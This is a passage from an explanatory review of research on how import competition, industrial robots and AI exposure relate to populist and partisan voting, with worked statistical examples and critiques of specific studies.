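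The re-analysis therefore does not confirm the European finding, but it also does not show that imports had no effect. Once the controls remove most of the variation in the shocks, the data contain too little information to distinguish a large effect from none. Park writes that the main lesson is about correct statistical procedure rather than a reversal of the original findings, though he also concludes that the causal case for them is weak.

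His own evidence has gaps. The original authors had published only their finished exposure measure, so he rebuilt its components from public data, which he could do for only 2001 to 2007 of the original 20 years. His version correlates at 0.87 with the original measure and 0.90 with its instrument. He re-tested nationalism scores but not the radical right's vote share, and he had no data to test for earlier trends. The unfinished manuscript also lacks a description of the estimation steps, and its text contradicts its table in one place. He writes that treating industries as the observations gives much smaller effects and larger standard errors, but the table shows identical effects and, before the controls are added, smaller standard errors. A finished version might have resolved these problems, but until someone redoes the work with the full data, the European result is better treated as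 a correlation than as an established effect.

### Why regions move more than individuals

If imports push regions toward nationalists, people whose jobs are threatened by imports should hold more nationalist views than their neighbors. Researchers have struggled to find this pattern in surveys. *Anti-Globalization Sentiment* (Bisbee and Rosendorff, 2024) lists several studies that found little or no sign of it. In one, on the 2016 US election, racial attitudes and hostility to foreigners predicted the shift toward Donald Trump much better than exposure to trade did.

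Their explanation is that most surveys ignore how hard it would be for a worker to find another job. They scored occupations on six measures, including analytical work, routine manual work and how easily the job could move abroad, and used the scores to calculate how different each occupation was from every other. They then weighted these differences by how common the other jobs were in the worker's state and industry. A fence erector could learn structural ironwork fairly quickly but would need years of training to become a software engineer, so a layoff is more frightening where most jobs are in software.

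Import competition in a worker's industry reduced support for NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, by 3% on average. Among workers who would find it hardest to change jobs, the drop was about 10 percentage points. A survey can easily miss an effect concentrated in one group. If support falls 10 points among a fifth of workers and 1.25 points among the rest, the average drop is only 3 points. Bisbee and Rosendorff found similar patterns for isolationism and hostility to foreigners.

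However, someone can turn against NAFTA without changing parties. Surveys that followed the same Americans through the 2012, 2016 and 2020 elections found that trade-related layoffs made people more protectionist but had little if any connection with how they voted.

Sociotropic concern may explain more of the gap. Colantone and Stanig matched about 60,000 survey respondents to the import growth in their regions and found that its effect on radical-right voting did not differ significantly between service workers, public employees, the unemployed and others. If a teacher and a factory worker in the same declining town both move to the right, comparing the two will show no effect of having an exposed job, but comparing their town with a less exposed one will show an effect.

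If people react politically to what happens around them, workers whose jobs AI can do and their neighbors may react alike, and a survey comparing the two groups could miss that reaction. But the European evidence for a shared response uses the same exposure measure that Park questioned, so it doesn't independently support the regional result.

### How much of the populist vote trade explains

Margalit (2019) concluded in *Economic Insecurity and the Causes of Populism, Reconsidered* that economic insecurity explains only a modest share of support for populists. In a shorter column, *Economic causes of populism*, Margalit objected that researchers confuse the claim that economic insecurity explains much of the populist vote with the claim that it moves enough votes to change the outcome of some elections.

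The American results show that trade exposure can affect votes without explaining much of a candidate's support. By 2016, the difference in exposure between more and less exposed counties added about one point to the Republican presidential candidate's vote share in the more exposed ones. Trump won about 49% of the two-party vote that year, so one point is about 2% of his support. It is also small compared with the variation in county swings from 2000 to 2016, which had a standard deviation of about 10 points. There was no national Republican surge to explain, since the party's share was slightly lower in 2016 than in 2000.

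Yet Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than one percentage point each, so moving half a point of the vote from him to Hillary Clinton in all three would have made her president. Autor and colleagues calculated that this would have happened if the China shock had been half as large between 2000 and 2014 and everything else had stayed the same. But in an election this close, anything worth half a point was decisive, including a campaign visit or a news story, so the calculation does not show that trade was more important than the other causes.

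In Europe the share could be much larger, because radical-right parties were small. A region at the 75th percentile of import growth gave them about 0.66 points more than one at the 25th, or 13% of their 5% average. A rough estimate of trade's total contribution multiplies average import growth by its effect:

0.08 × 13.2 points = 1.06 points, or 21% of the radical-right vote

This assumes that the regional effect holds nationally and that the original estimate is valid, which Park's work puts in doubt. It also counts only imports from the two years before each election. Even under those assumptions, the margin of error runs from 5% to 37% of the vote. That range includes both Margalit's modest share and some other researchers' estimate that economic shocks and insecurity explain around a third of recent surges in populism.

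Part of that disagreement comes from using different denominators. Some estimates divide the effect of imports by the party's growth, while others divide it by the party's total vote, which includes supporters it already had. If a party rises from 10% to 16% of the vote and imports account for 2 points of the rise, they explain a third of the growth but only an eighth of the total vote. The share of growth is more useful for forecasting whether opposition will grow, and the share of the total vote is more useful for explaining why most supporters hold their views.

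Another reply to Margalit is that economic hardship can affect votes by changing cultural attitudes. If imports make people hostile to immigrants, and that hostility wins votes for nationalists, anyone who controls for hostility will attribute to culture an effect that trade caused. *The Surge of Economic Nationalism in Western Europe* (Colantone and Stanig, 2019) treats economic explanations as both competing with and complementing cultural ones.

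### Whether trade works through culture

A cultural backlash is a reaction against social change, such as immigration or the declining status of a majority group. Equitable Growth's *Countering right-wing populism* (2025) describes deep disagreement over whether to favor economic or cultural explanations. But some researchers have tested whether trade shocks contribute to cultural backlash.

Hays, Lim and Spoon (2019) found that, in their data, regional import shocks raised support for far-right parties by increasing hostility to immigrants. They found no evidence that trade increased support for right-wing populists by making people worry about the economy. They consider the division between economic and cultural causes artificial, since each can produce the other.

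Federico Ferrara's *Why Does Import Competition Favor Republicans?* (2023) also examined cultural backlash as the link between import competition and Republican support. Bisbee and Rosendorff describe his earlier work with Cerrato and Ruggieri as suggesting that Chinese import shocks make Americans view immigrants and minorities more negatively.

Tests of this kind typically have two steps. Suppose an import shock raises the share of people hostile to immigrants by 5 percentage points, and hostile people are 20 points more likely to vote for the far right than otherwise similar people. The shock then adds 0.05 × 20 = 1 point to the far-right vote through hostility. The instrument deals with confounding in the first step but not the second, because hostility isn't randomly assigned. If a distrustful temperament makes people both dislike immigrants and vote for the far right, the 20-point estimate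 is too high, and so is the part of the effect attributed to culture.

News may also link trade shocks to voting. Autor and colleagues found that Fox News's share of the cable news audience grew about 5 percentage points more between 2004 and 2012 in commuting zones with high import exposure than in those with low exposure. The gains were larger among non-Hispanic whites. Viewers may have wanted news that matched views they already held, or they may have learned from it whom to blame.

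Margalit finds that voters' concern about immigration has little to do with its effect on their own finances. He also thinks researchers neglect the possibility that unease about social change makes people both unhappy with the economy and more likely to vote for populists. This possibility is a serious problem for surveys that ask people how insecure they feel. It is less of a problem for trade-shock studies, because local unease did not make Chinese factories more productive. However, places with many exposed industries may also have been uneasy for other reasons.

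### Local decline and austerity

Many exposed regions were in trouble long before the surge in Chinese imports. *Populism in Place* dates the decline of traditional manufacturing in rich countries to the early 1970s, when technology and competition from poorer countries began to devastate many industries. A study that measures only the imports of the 2000s could attribute anger that had been building for 30 years to China. It could also understate the political effects of economic decline, because it compares places only by their latest losses.

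People who never worked in a factory still see the effects of factory layoffs on their town. *Local Decline and Populism* (2025), by Fetzer, Edenhofer and Garg, used vacant high-street shops in England and Wales as a visible sign of decline, and found more support for the populist UK Independence Party where there were more of them. This is a correlation, and shops can close because of online shopping as well as lost factory wages. But visible decline might explain why a retired teacher would react to layoffs that never threatened her income.

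Austerity, or cuts to public spending, is another rival cause. Park describes a study by Gabriel, Klein and Pessoa that estimates its effect on political extremism by combining national spending cuts with each region's dependence on government money. The poorest industrial regions often depend on that money most, so a researcher who leaves out austerity may attribute to imports voting changes that spending cuts caused.

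But imports can also cause the cuts. Autor and colleagues cite evidence that trade shocks reduce local tax revenue and house prices while raising demand for government benefits. A town that loses its factory may then close its library, so adjusting for library closures would remove part of the effect of imports. Only cuts that national governments made for unrelated reasons are a separate explanation for the vote, and researchers have to distinguish them from cuts that followed factory closures before deciding how much of the vote to attribute to trade and how much to the unrelated cuts.

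## Studies of robots, automation and populist voting

Automation is a closer precedent for AI than imports are, because the work goes to machines rather than to people abroad. Most studies find that people and places exposed to automation vote more for the populist right. It is harder to show that robots caused the shift, because imports and a long industrial decline hit many of the same towns. The main studies also did not measure whether voters blamed robots.

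### Two ways to measure automation

One way to measure automation is to count robots. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, publishes yearly figures for each country and industry. Researchers put these counts into the same shift-share formula they use for imports, so a region with many car workers gets a high score when the country's car makers buy many robots, even if factories in the region bought none. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) point out in *Political machinery* that these counts leave out software, the kind of automation most like AI.

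The other way is to score occupations by their routine-task content, or how much of the work follows well-defined procedures. A common index is the natural logarithm of an occupation's routine score minus the logarithms of its manual and abstract scores. With invented scores of 8 for routine, 1 for manual and 4 for abstract work, a bookkeeper's index would be ln 8 − ln 1 − ln 4 = 0.69. A nursing aide with scores of 2, 8 and 2 would get −2.08. The index covers office jobs as well as factory jobs, but it does not show whether employers have introduced any machines.

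Researchers usually match robot counts to regional election results, and match surveys of people's jobs and votes to scores of how exposed each occupation is to automation. The survey method can make the people whom automation hurt most look unexposed, because someone who loses a car-factory job to a robot and becomes a janitor now has a low-scoring occupation, and someone still out of work has no occupation to score.

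### Vulnerable workers in Europe

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, avoided the trap by estimating which job each person would probably have held before robots spread. They studied voters in 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. An earlier version, *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), gives the formula:

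Exposure = ΔR × Σ_j p_j θ_j

Here p_j is the probability that a person of that age, gender, education and region would have worked in occupation j in the early 1990s. The score θ_j measures how easily machines could take over the occupation, and ΔR is the percentage growth in the country's robots over the two years before the election.

For example, in a country where the number of robots grew by 20%, a hypothetical male voter without a degree would have had a 60% chance of being a machine operator (score 0.9) and a 40% chance of being a driver (0.7), so his exposure is 0.20 × (0.54 + 0.28) ≈ 0.16. A hypothetical graduate with a 10% chance of being an operator and a 90% chance of being a teacher (0.05) has an exposure of about 0.03.

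In the 2019 version, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure (0.051) raised the probability of voting for a radical-right party by 2.8 percentage points. The published article has the same figure, against a baseline of 4.8%, according to Inkstick Media's *The Italian Job*, and an effect on the radical left about a third as strong. The estimate depends on who judges which jobs machines can do. When the 2019 version replaced the expert-based scores with workers' opinions from 1997 on whether new technology would reduce the number of jobs, the effect fell to 1.3 points.

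Exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract, and more likely to say that their household income was insufficient and that they expected to be unemployed within a year. These could plausibly explain how robots influence voting, but they are complaints about work and money rather than about machines.

The measure solves the occupation problem by combining age, gender, education and region, so researchers can't also adjust for all of those traits separately. Men without degrees may vote for the radical right because of immigration or religion, and researchers would then attribute some of those votes to robots. The instrument doesn't remove this problem, because it replaces the country's robot growth with that of other countries but leaves the part based on personal traits unchanged.

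Anelli and colleagues tried to deal with this by adjusting for people's social class, basic values and views on gay rights. The adjustment reduced the radical-right coefficient by about a quarter, from 0.55 to 0.42. Economic insecurity may change people's values, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. Adding separate trends for each region hardly changed the result. The association is therefore solid, though some of it may still be due to education or gender rather than automation.

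The 2019 version also compared regions, using 83 elections in 14 countries. A one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure raised the radical right's vote share by 1.8 percentage points, compared with an average share of 5.7%. That estimate doesn't depend on personal traits, but it relies on only eleven manufacturing industries, of which car making uses robots most. Eleven industries provide few independent shocks by the standards of newer shift-share research.

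Im and co-authors (2019) studied people in eleven Western European countries and scored each person's current occupation by the share of its workers whose tasks machines could largely take over. As the score rose from 0 to 0.6, the predicted probability of voting for the radical right rose by 3.9 percentage points, and the predicted probability of voting for a mainstream right party fell by 16 percentage points.

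The pattern held mainly among people who said they were coping on their income or living comfortably. People who found it difficult to live on their income were not significantly more likely to vote for the radical right as their risk from automation increased. A fear of losing what one has fits this result better than hardship alone, which should have produced the strongest reaction among the poorest. But Im and co-authors had no data on whether people felt threatened by automation, so they had to assume that those at risk sensed it.

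### People who gain from new technology

Unlike with imports, the people who benefit from robots often live near the people who lose. Imports have ruined whole industrial districts, whereas the firms that buy robots tend to be successful, as Colantone noted in a Bocconi University article. In Germany, according to research that Anelli and colleagues cite, robots eliminated manufacturing jobs but services added others. Fewer factory jobs were open to people starting work, and the earnings of low- and medium-skill workers fell.

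Anelli and colleagues summarize Gallego, Kurer and Schöll's study of computers in British workplaces. Educated workers in industries that invested heavily in information technology benefited from it, and they became more likely to vote Conservative and less likely to vote Labour. Workers who lost out were more likely to support the populist UK Independence Party, but the data were too limited for general claims about this group.

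A regional average can hide opposite reactions to automation. If robots raise support for populists by 20 points among a tenth of a region's voters and lower it by 15 points among another tenth, support in the region as a whole rises by (0.1 × 20) − (0.1 × 15) = 0.5 points. Automation has then changed support substantially among a fifth of voters, but a researcher looking at the regional average could conclude that it hardly matters. Anelli and colleagues give this as a reason to measure each person's exposure. They found that comparing regions masked much of the economic distress and political dissatisfaction among individuals.

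### Trade and automation in the same regression

Imports and robots both hit manufacturing and were hardest on workers without degrees. *Voting for Populism in Europe* (Milner, 2021) cites evidence that Chinese competition pushed firms to adopt new technology, so some of the effect of robots may be a delayed effect of trade. *What Drives Populist Votes* (Fetzer and Gold, 2019) notes that the financial crisis came at about the same time, which makes the effects even harder to separate.

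Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2015), in *Untangling Trade and Technology*, showed that trade and technology can affect local job markets differently. They analyzed Chinese import exposure and the local share of routine jobs together across American commuting zones from 1980 to 2007. Places exposed to imports lost jobs overall, especially in manufacturing and among people without degrees. Places with many routine jobs had no net loss, but middle-skill work shrank while high-skill and low-skill work grew. The damage from imports grew in the 2000s, while the effect of computers moved from factories to offices.

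Their method works best when the two exposures affect different places and the data measure both well. With accurate data, a regression that includes both causes gives the effect of each while holding the other constant. If one is measured less accurately, the regression can attribute its effect to the other.

Suppose each unit of imports and each unit of robots adds exactly 1 point to the populist vote. The two have a correlation of 0.6, and each has a variance of 1. The import data are perfect, but half the variation in the robot data is random error, which raises its variance to 2. The regression then chooses the two effects, b for imports and c for robots, that satisfy

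b + 0.6c = 1.6

0.6b + 2c = 1.6

The 1.6 on the right is each cause's own effect of 1 plus 0.6 from its correlation with the other cause. The solution is b = 1.37 and c = 0.39, so imports appear to have more than three times the effect of robots, although their true effects are equal.

Robot data probably contain more error than import data. The China study had import figures for 397 industries, whereas the European robot study had robot counts for eleven, and the early counts for several countries were not broken down by industry. A small packaging machine and a large welding arm also each count as one robot.

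Milner's study shows how much results can depend on the choice of model. She compared 15 Western European countries from 1990 to 2018, putting imports, foreign investment, immigration, robots and routine jobs into one model. The table shows the estimated effect of each on the populist right's vote share, with standard errors in brackets. The units differ between rows, so the figures can be compared across a row but not down a column.

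| | Basic model | With an instrument for imports | With routine jobs added | With both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Robots | 3.58 (1.71) | 2.80 (1.80) | 2.11 (1.59) | 1.56 (1.64) |
| Chinese imports | 2.45 (1.01) | 4.80 (1.54) | 2.27 (0.96) | 4.30 (1.55) |
| Routine jobs | – | – | 7.07 (2.87) | 6.59 (2.79) |

In the basic model, a one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure is associated with a populist-right vote about 0.7 points higher, compared with 1.1 points for imports. The robot estimate falls by more than half in stricter models and is statistically significant only in the first column. The import estimate nearly doubles when Milner uses the instrument for imports, which removes some of the error in the import data. She had no instrument for robots, so the error in the robot data remains.

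Controlling for routine jobs is also a questionable way to test the effect of robots. Robots replace routine work, so if they affected a region's votes through its routine jobs, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. Milner's individual data give a similar result to the stricter models. People in routine occupations were more likely to vote for the populist right, but people in regions with more new robots were not.

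There are other reasons not to conclude from the table that trade explains populist voting better than robots do. Milner measured employment for industry as a whole rather than for each branch, so in any one election a region's import and robot scores both rise with how industrial it is. Only differences between countries and years can separate them. About 24% of the data were missing, and she filled the gaps with statistical estimates. Her import instrument also follows the European design that Park's re-analysis called into question.

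In Austria, Bekhtiar (2025) estimated that the decline of manufacturing explains about a third of the far right's gains between 1995 and 2019, and that trade and automation contributed roughly equally. The one-third estimate is probably more reliable, because lost factory jobs can be measured without separating the effects of robots from those of imports. The even split depends on that separation, so it has all the problems described above.

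### Would fewer robots have changed the 2016 election?

Frey and colleagues claimed that Hillary Clinton would have won the 2016 US presidential election if robot exposure had not increased in the preceding years. They compared the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 across 3,108 counties, and measured exposure as the growth in robots per thousand workers from 2011 to 2015.

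Before any adjustments, each additional robot per thousand workers was associated with 2.0 points more for Donald Trump. Adjusting for demographics and the local economy, including Chinese imports, offshoring and routine jobs, lowered this to 1.2 points. Comparing counties only with others in the same state lowered it to 0.5. Using an instrumental variable raised the within-state estimate to 1.3, and Frey and colleagues used that figure to estimate how each state would have voted with less robot growth.

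The third column of the table below gives their result if robot growth had been 95% lower. The last column scales the shift down to the 0.5-point estimate from the same model without the instrument. Positive numbers are Trump leads, in percentage points.

| | Actual margin | Their estimate, 95% less robot growth | With the smaller effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Michigan | 0.22 | −3.75 | −1.43 |
| Wisconsin | 0.76 | −0.26 | 0.34 |
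| Pennsylvania | 0.72 | −0.01 | 0.42 |

Clinton needed all three states to win, and Pennsylvania flips by only a hundredth of a point. If the true effect were even slightly smaller than 1.3, Trump would still have won. The margin of error runs from about 0.6 to 2.1, so even if the method is sound, the chance that Pennsylvania would have flipped is not much better than 50%. At the low end of that range, only Michigan flips.

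The claim also depends on robot growth stopping almost completely. With 75% less growth, Trump still wins by 280 electoral votes to 258.

Another assumption is that robots, and not something else about the places that had them, changed how people voted. The instrument behind the 1.3 figure uses each area's industry mix in 1980 instead of 2011, which rules out some local shocks. But it still uses the actual growth of robots in American industries, so the estimate would be wrong if a boom or slump in an industry affected both its robot purchases and its workers' politics. To deal with this, Frey and colleagues built a second instrument from robots in ten European countries. In the within-state model, it barely predicts American robots, with an F-statistic of 1.0, and gives an estimate of 6.8 with a standard error of 5.9. This instrument is better designed, but it is too weak to confirm or contradict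 the result.

The calculation also assumes that each new robot has the same effect everywhere. Michigan's predicted swing is about four points, far more than any other state's in the table of close races, because the car industry buys so many robots. It is a guess that the hundredth robot in a car town changes as many votes as the first in a furniture town. The calculation treats counties with no new robots as unaffected, although people there may have read about automation or competed for work with those it displaced.

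The weakest assumption is that everything else would have stayed the same. Without new robots, some car makers might have moved production to Mexico, eliminating as many jobs in Michigan. Clinton might have campaigned differently in a state she expected to win easily. The effect of one economic shock can also depend on what other shocks have already done to a place. Baccini and Sattler (2020) found that austerity raised populist votes in economically vulnerable regions of Western countries but had little effect elsewhere.

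Robots probably helped Trump somewhat, since the estimate was positive in every model that Frey and colleagues ran. But Autor and colleagues calculated that the same three states would also have flipped with a smaller China shock. Both claims could be right, because reducing either cause might have been enough to flip them.

### Voting for parties that rarely mentioned robots

Trump barely mentioned technology in 2016. He promised to bring back mining and manufacturing jobs, though machines had taken many of them long before. Frey and colleagues doubt that many voters noticed that keeping this promise would mean restricting automation. In Europe, according to Anelli and colleagues, exposure to automation moved people toward the protectionist right and away from the pro-trade left and the liberal right. Some radical-right platforms included taxes on companies that adopt robots, but nationalism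 and hostility to immigration defined these parties much more.

As with AI, many people had opinions about automation, but it was not much on their minds when they voted. Frey and colleagues cite a 2014 survey of unemployed Americans aged 25 to 54, in which 35% gave jobs being replaced by technology as a major or minor reason they weren't working, slightly more than the 32% who cited jobs going overseas. These respondents were shown a list of reasons, which partly explains the gap between their 35% and the 1% of laid-off workers who named AI or automation unprompted in 2026. In a 2017 Pew survey, 58% said there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can replace with machines.

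One reason is that few politicians offered them anything on the subject. *Elections, Right-wing Populism, and Political-economic Polarization* (Gonzalez-Rostani, 2026) combines a formal model of party competition with data on people who switched parties in the United States and Germany and the text of speeches and manifestos. Routine workers and workers at risk of automation were overrepresented among those who switched to right-wing populists, including people who had voted for the mainstream left. The populists aimed messages about economic anxiety and cultural grievance at electorally important groups. This is good evidence that parties influence which way discontented voters turn, though the study can't establish how many would have switched without the messages.

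It is less obvious why these voters did not turn left, since workers at risk of automation tend to favor more redistribution. Anelli and colleagues suggest that tight government budgets made promises of compensation less believable, and that the mainstream left and right had come to resemble each other on welfare. They also point to the decline of unions, which used to connect factory workers to left-wing parties. Stanig told Dolan (2022), in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, that he and his colleagues suspected this decline was partly responsible and were collecting data to test it.

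Misattribution is the other common explanation. Anelli and colleagues cite experiments in which people wanted protection from trade even when technology had caused the job losses. They also note that researchers often attribute the success of radical-right parties to voters' hostility to immigrants, which may be misdirected in the same way. But voters may have been hostile to immigrants before automation affected them. The 2021 article by Anelli and colleagues found that exposure to automation predicted radical-right voting even after adjusting for this hostility, so changed views of immigrants probably don't account for the whole effect.

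A machine operator who loses his job and votes for an anti-immigration party may believe that immigrants took it. He may instead know that a robot replaced him, and vote for the only party that seems angry about factory closures. Or he may have voted for the party because of immigration, and would have done so even if he had kept his job.

Exposure to robots can therefore change an election without turning anyone against robots, so a large effect on votes is not evidence that voters want limits on the technology. The lack of an anti-robot party also does not show that robots did no harm. To find out which of these machine operators is typical, a researcher would have to change what workers believe about why they lost their jobs without changing the job losses themselves, and none of the robot studies did that.

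## Studies of AI exposure and political preferences

If AI affects politics as robots did, people whose work it can do should be moving toward the populist right. Research on AI and voting is only a few years old, and some studies find a shift toward the populist right while others find a shift away from it. In the United States, Democrats have done better in counties where more employers want AI skills.

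Two European studies contradict each other most directly. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (Lall, 2026) found that Western Europeans in more exposed occupations are less supportive of redistribution, left-wing parties and the populist right, and more supportive of the mainstream right. Lall argues that these workers expect AI to raise their pay without putting their jobs at much greater risk. *How does AI automation impact workers’ political behaviour?* (Padilla) found more support for radical-right parties among exposed workers, and linked it to declining political trust and to workers blaming migration for the effects of technology.

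In *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated*, Knotz (2025) used workers' own expectations instead of scoring their occupations. Higher-educated workers who thought a robot, software or AI would probably replace them within five years were more likely to support populist right-wing parties and less likely to support the left. Another study by Knotz, *The Political Effects of the AI Revolution*, separates exposure from complementarity, which is how far AI helps workers rather than replacing them.

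The main American studies compare places. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) counts job ads that ask for AI skills. *The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026), a Brookings Institution analysis, matches the tasks people use Anthropic's Claude for with each county's mix of jobs.

| Study | Data | Measure of exposure | Finding |
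|---|---|---|---|
| Lall | Western Europe, observational and experimental data | Occupation | Less support for redistribution, the left and the populist right; more for the mainstream right |
| Padilla | 26 European countries, 2016–2022 | Overlap between patents and an occupation's tasks | More support for the radical right |
| *The Political Effects of the AI Revolution* | Several waves of the European Social Survey | Exposure and complementarity | Both together: less support for redistribution and right-wing populists. High complementarity without exposure: more support for both |
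| Knotz | 27 countries, October–November 2022 | Workers' own expectation of replacement | More support for the populist right, less for the left |
| Antoniades and colleagues | 2,715 US counties, 2020–2024 | Growth in the share of job ads asking for AI skills | Democratic presidential vote 3.4 points higher per standard deviation |
| Muro and colleagues | US counties, 2024 | Use of Claude in each county's occupations | 62 of the 100 most exposed counties voted Democratic |

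### Why the findings conflict

One reason is that each measure picks out different jobs. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) shows that models differ widely in which occupations they predict are vulnerable to AI. In the example below, which uses invented figures, one index scores how well chatbots handle a job's tasks, another scores how many AI patents describe those tasks, and the four occupations are equally common.

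| | Chatbot index | Patent index | Radical-right vote |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lawyers | 0.9 | 0.3 | 8% |
| Clerks | 0.8 | 0.5 | 16% |
| Laboratory technicians | 0.4 | 0.9 | 18% |
| Roofers | 0.1 | 0.4 | 20% |

For the same voters, a regression on the chatbot index would show the radical-right vote falling by 1.2 points for each extra 0.1 of exposure, while a regression on the patent index would show it rising by 1.0 point.

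Padilla's data end in 2022, and interviews for Knotz's 27-country survey finished just before ChatGPT came out. Some employers already used machine learning, but hardly any workers had tried a chatbot, so these studies can't show how people reacted to the technology that most voters now mean by AI.

Knotz's work on complementarity finds that workers with both high exposure and high complementarity tend to reject right-wing populists, but that this tendency has weakened over the last two decades. It was therefore strongest when AI could do very little office work, which would be odd if AI were the cause. The scores may instead identify a type of job whose holders already voted differently.

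The jobs that score high on AI exposure are mostly well-paid graduate jobs. One index, reproduced in *From Aspiration to Disillusion?* (Inglese, 2025), puts education managers, psychologists and loan officers near the top. People with high incomes tend to oppose redistribution, and graduates tend to avoid populist parties. A survey of well-paid office workers would therefore show roughly the pattern Lall found even if AI didn't exist, so the observational part of Lall's result depends on how completely it adjusts for pay, education and class.

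Occupational exposure scores also don't distinguish workers who gain from AI from workers who lose. A lawyer who drafts contracts twice as fast may have the same score as a clerk whose department is shrinking. Asking people whether they expect to lose their jobs separates the two, but it has the same problem as opinion polls, because someone gloomy about everything will also be gloomy about automation. Occupational scores avoid that problem because they don't depend on a person's mood.

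### Counties that hire for AI skills

Antoniades and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation rise in their measure of demand for AI skills raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote by 3.4 percentage points between 2020 and 2024. Democrats lost ground nationally between those elections, so the estimate mainly means that their vote share fell less in counties where demand for AI skills grew.

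They offer two explanations. The first is economic voting, in which people reward the party in power when the local economy does well. Joe Biden was president at the time, and the effect was about 5 points in Republican strongholds. In survey data, moderates and independents in places with more AI hiring were more likely to approve of Biden, less likely to report being unemployed and more positive about the economy. The second is that AI jobs attract graduates, who tend to vote Democratic. In Democratic strongholds, where the effect was about 2 points, the share of residents with degrees rose along with AI hiring.

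If the economic explanation is right, AI changed votes without changing anyone's opinion of AI, because voters credited the president for a local boom, just as they might blame a president for a slump that policy didn't cause. Antoniades and colleagues also used Google searches to check whether knowledge of AI explained their results, and concluded that it did not. In 2028, when a Republican will be in the White House, the economic explanation predicts that Republicans should benefit in counties with a lot of AI hiring, whereas if an influx of graduates explains the results, Democrats should still benefit.

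The size of the estimate is a reason to doubt it. One standard deviation is a rise of about 0.1 percentage points in the share of ads that ask for AI skills, or ten more ads in every 10,000. In a county with 100,000 voters, 3.4 points is 3,400 votes. Such a small change in hiring can't directly shift that many votes, so AI ads are probably a sign of something larger, such as an expanding technology sector or the arrival of young professionals. The estimate also doesn't fit easily with the others. With two main parties, a gain of 3.4 points for one should change the gap between them by almost 7, but the estimated effect on the Democrats' margin of victory is only about half a point.

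The measure isn't quite what its name suggests. Antoniades and colleagues call it labor-market tightness due to AI, and tightness normally means vacancies per unemployed person. But their formula divides one tightness figure by another, and the number of job seekers cancels out:

(AI ads ÷ job seekers) ÷ (all ads ÷ job seekers) = AI ads ÷ all ads

A county with 10,000 job ads, 50 of them for AI skills, gets the same score whether it has 5,000 unemployed people or 20,000. A rising score therefore shows that local employers want different skills, but it doesn't show whether workers have become scarce.

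The study's result held after adjusting for Chinese imports, robots, deindustrialization and COVID-19, and after leaving out individual counties. The study also reports that a placebo test on the 2016 and 2020 elections, before ChatGPT, supported its design. But remote work let many graduates move between counties after 2020, and a test on earlier elections can't detect the effect of those moves.

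Muro and colleagues found that 62 of the 100 counties most exposed to AI are Democratic, though Democrats won only a small minority of US counties in 2024. Those 62 contain 75% of the 100 counties' population. The exposure measure counts conversations in which Claude completes a task for the user twice as heavily as those in which it helps the user do it. Muro and colleagues make no causal claim about exposure and voting. They attribute the pattern to where people work and what skills they have, and note that education was already pushing these places toward Democrats.

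Muro and colleagues still expect heavily Democratic counties to have some of the most agitated voters of the AI era. That prediction depends on exposed workers feeling threatened. Hartley and colleagues found that exposed American workers were slightly more afraid of losing their jobs, but the workers Lall studied tended to expect gains. If Muro and colleagues are right, the swing states where exposure would matter most are Arizona and Georgia, which are among the 15 most exposed states. Nevada is the least exposed of all.

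### Party differences in using and fearing AI

*The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) examines whether individual Democrats and Republicans respond to AI differently, which county results can't show. It uses the Gallup Workforce Panel, which repeatedly surveys a large sample of American workers. The share of Democrats who used AI at work at least a few times a week rose from 13.2% in the second quarter of 2024 to 30.1% in the first quarter of 2026. Among Republicans, it rose from 9.6% to 25%.

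The table shows what happened to the gap in 2024–2025 as they adjusted for other differences between the parties' supporters.

| Adjusted for | Democrats' lead in frequent AI use (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Survey date only | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| Education | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Education, demographics, occupation and industry | −2.1 | 0.9 |

Education alone accounted for most of the gap in AI use between Democrats and Republicans, because 57% of the Democrats in the sample had a college degree, compared with 30% of the Republicans. Among people of similar background in similar jobs, Republicans were slightly more likely to use AI. Democrats' occupations were also 0.18 standard deviations more exposed to AI, but this difference almost disappeared after adjusting for education, demographics and industry.

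This is good evidence that Republicans aren't avoiding AI because of their politics. The unadjusted gap still matters for elections because, if AI eliminates office jobs, more Democrats than Republicans will lose theirs, even though the difference comes from education.

Fear of losing a job to AI has only recently begun to differ by party. Across 2024 and 2025, 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought that technology or AI was likely to eliminate their job within five years, a difference well within the margin of error. By the first quarter of 2026, the gap was 4.2 points, according to Bloom and Makridis's updated study. The education and occupations of each party's supporters can't have changed much in a few months, so Bloom and Makridis suggest that beliefs may be starting to diverge faster than working conditions.

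Party leaders may have begun to influence what their supporters think about AI. General economic pessimism could also be responsible, since Democrats and Republicans disagreed far more about the state of the economy in 2026 than about AI. The panel could help distinguish these explanations by asking the same people how likely they are to lose their job for any reason. If the parties' supporters diverged just as much on that question, the 4.2 points would be weak evidence about attitudes to AI. The result also comes from a single quarter and may not persist.

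### What using AI does to political views

Surveys can't show whether using AI changes people's views of it, so Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) ran an experiment in *Rage Against the Machine?* In July 2023, they recruited 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. Every participant improved a work email, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were and answered questions about a complex passage. The researchers encouraged 504 participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

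The people who used ChatGPT were no more afraid of losing their jobs to technology than those who did not. They were more likely to think that AI would benefit them and society, and less likely to want the government to restrict AI. They also supported more generous social policies and placed themselves further to the left.

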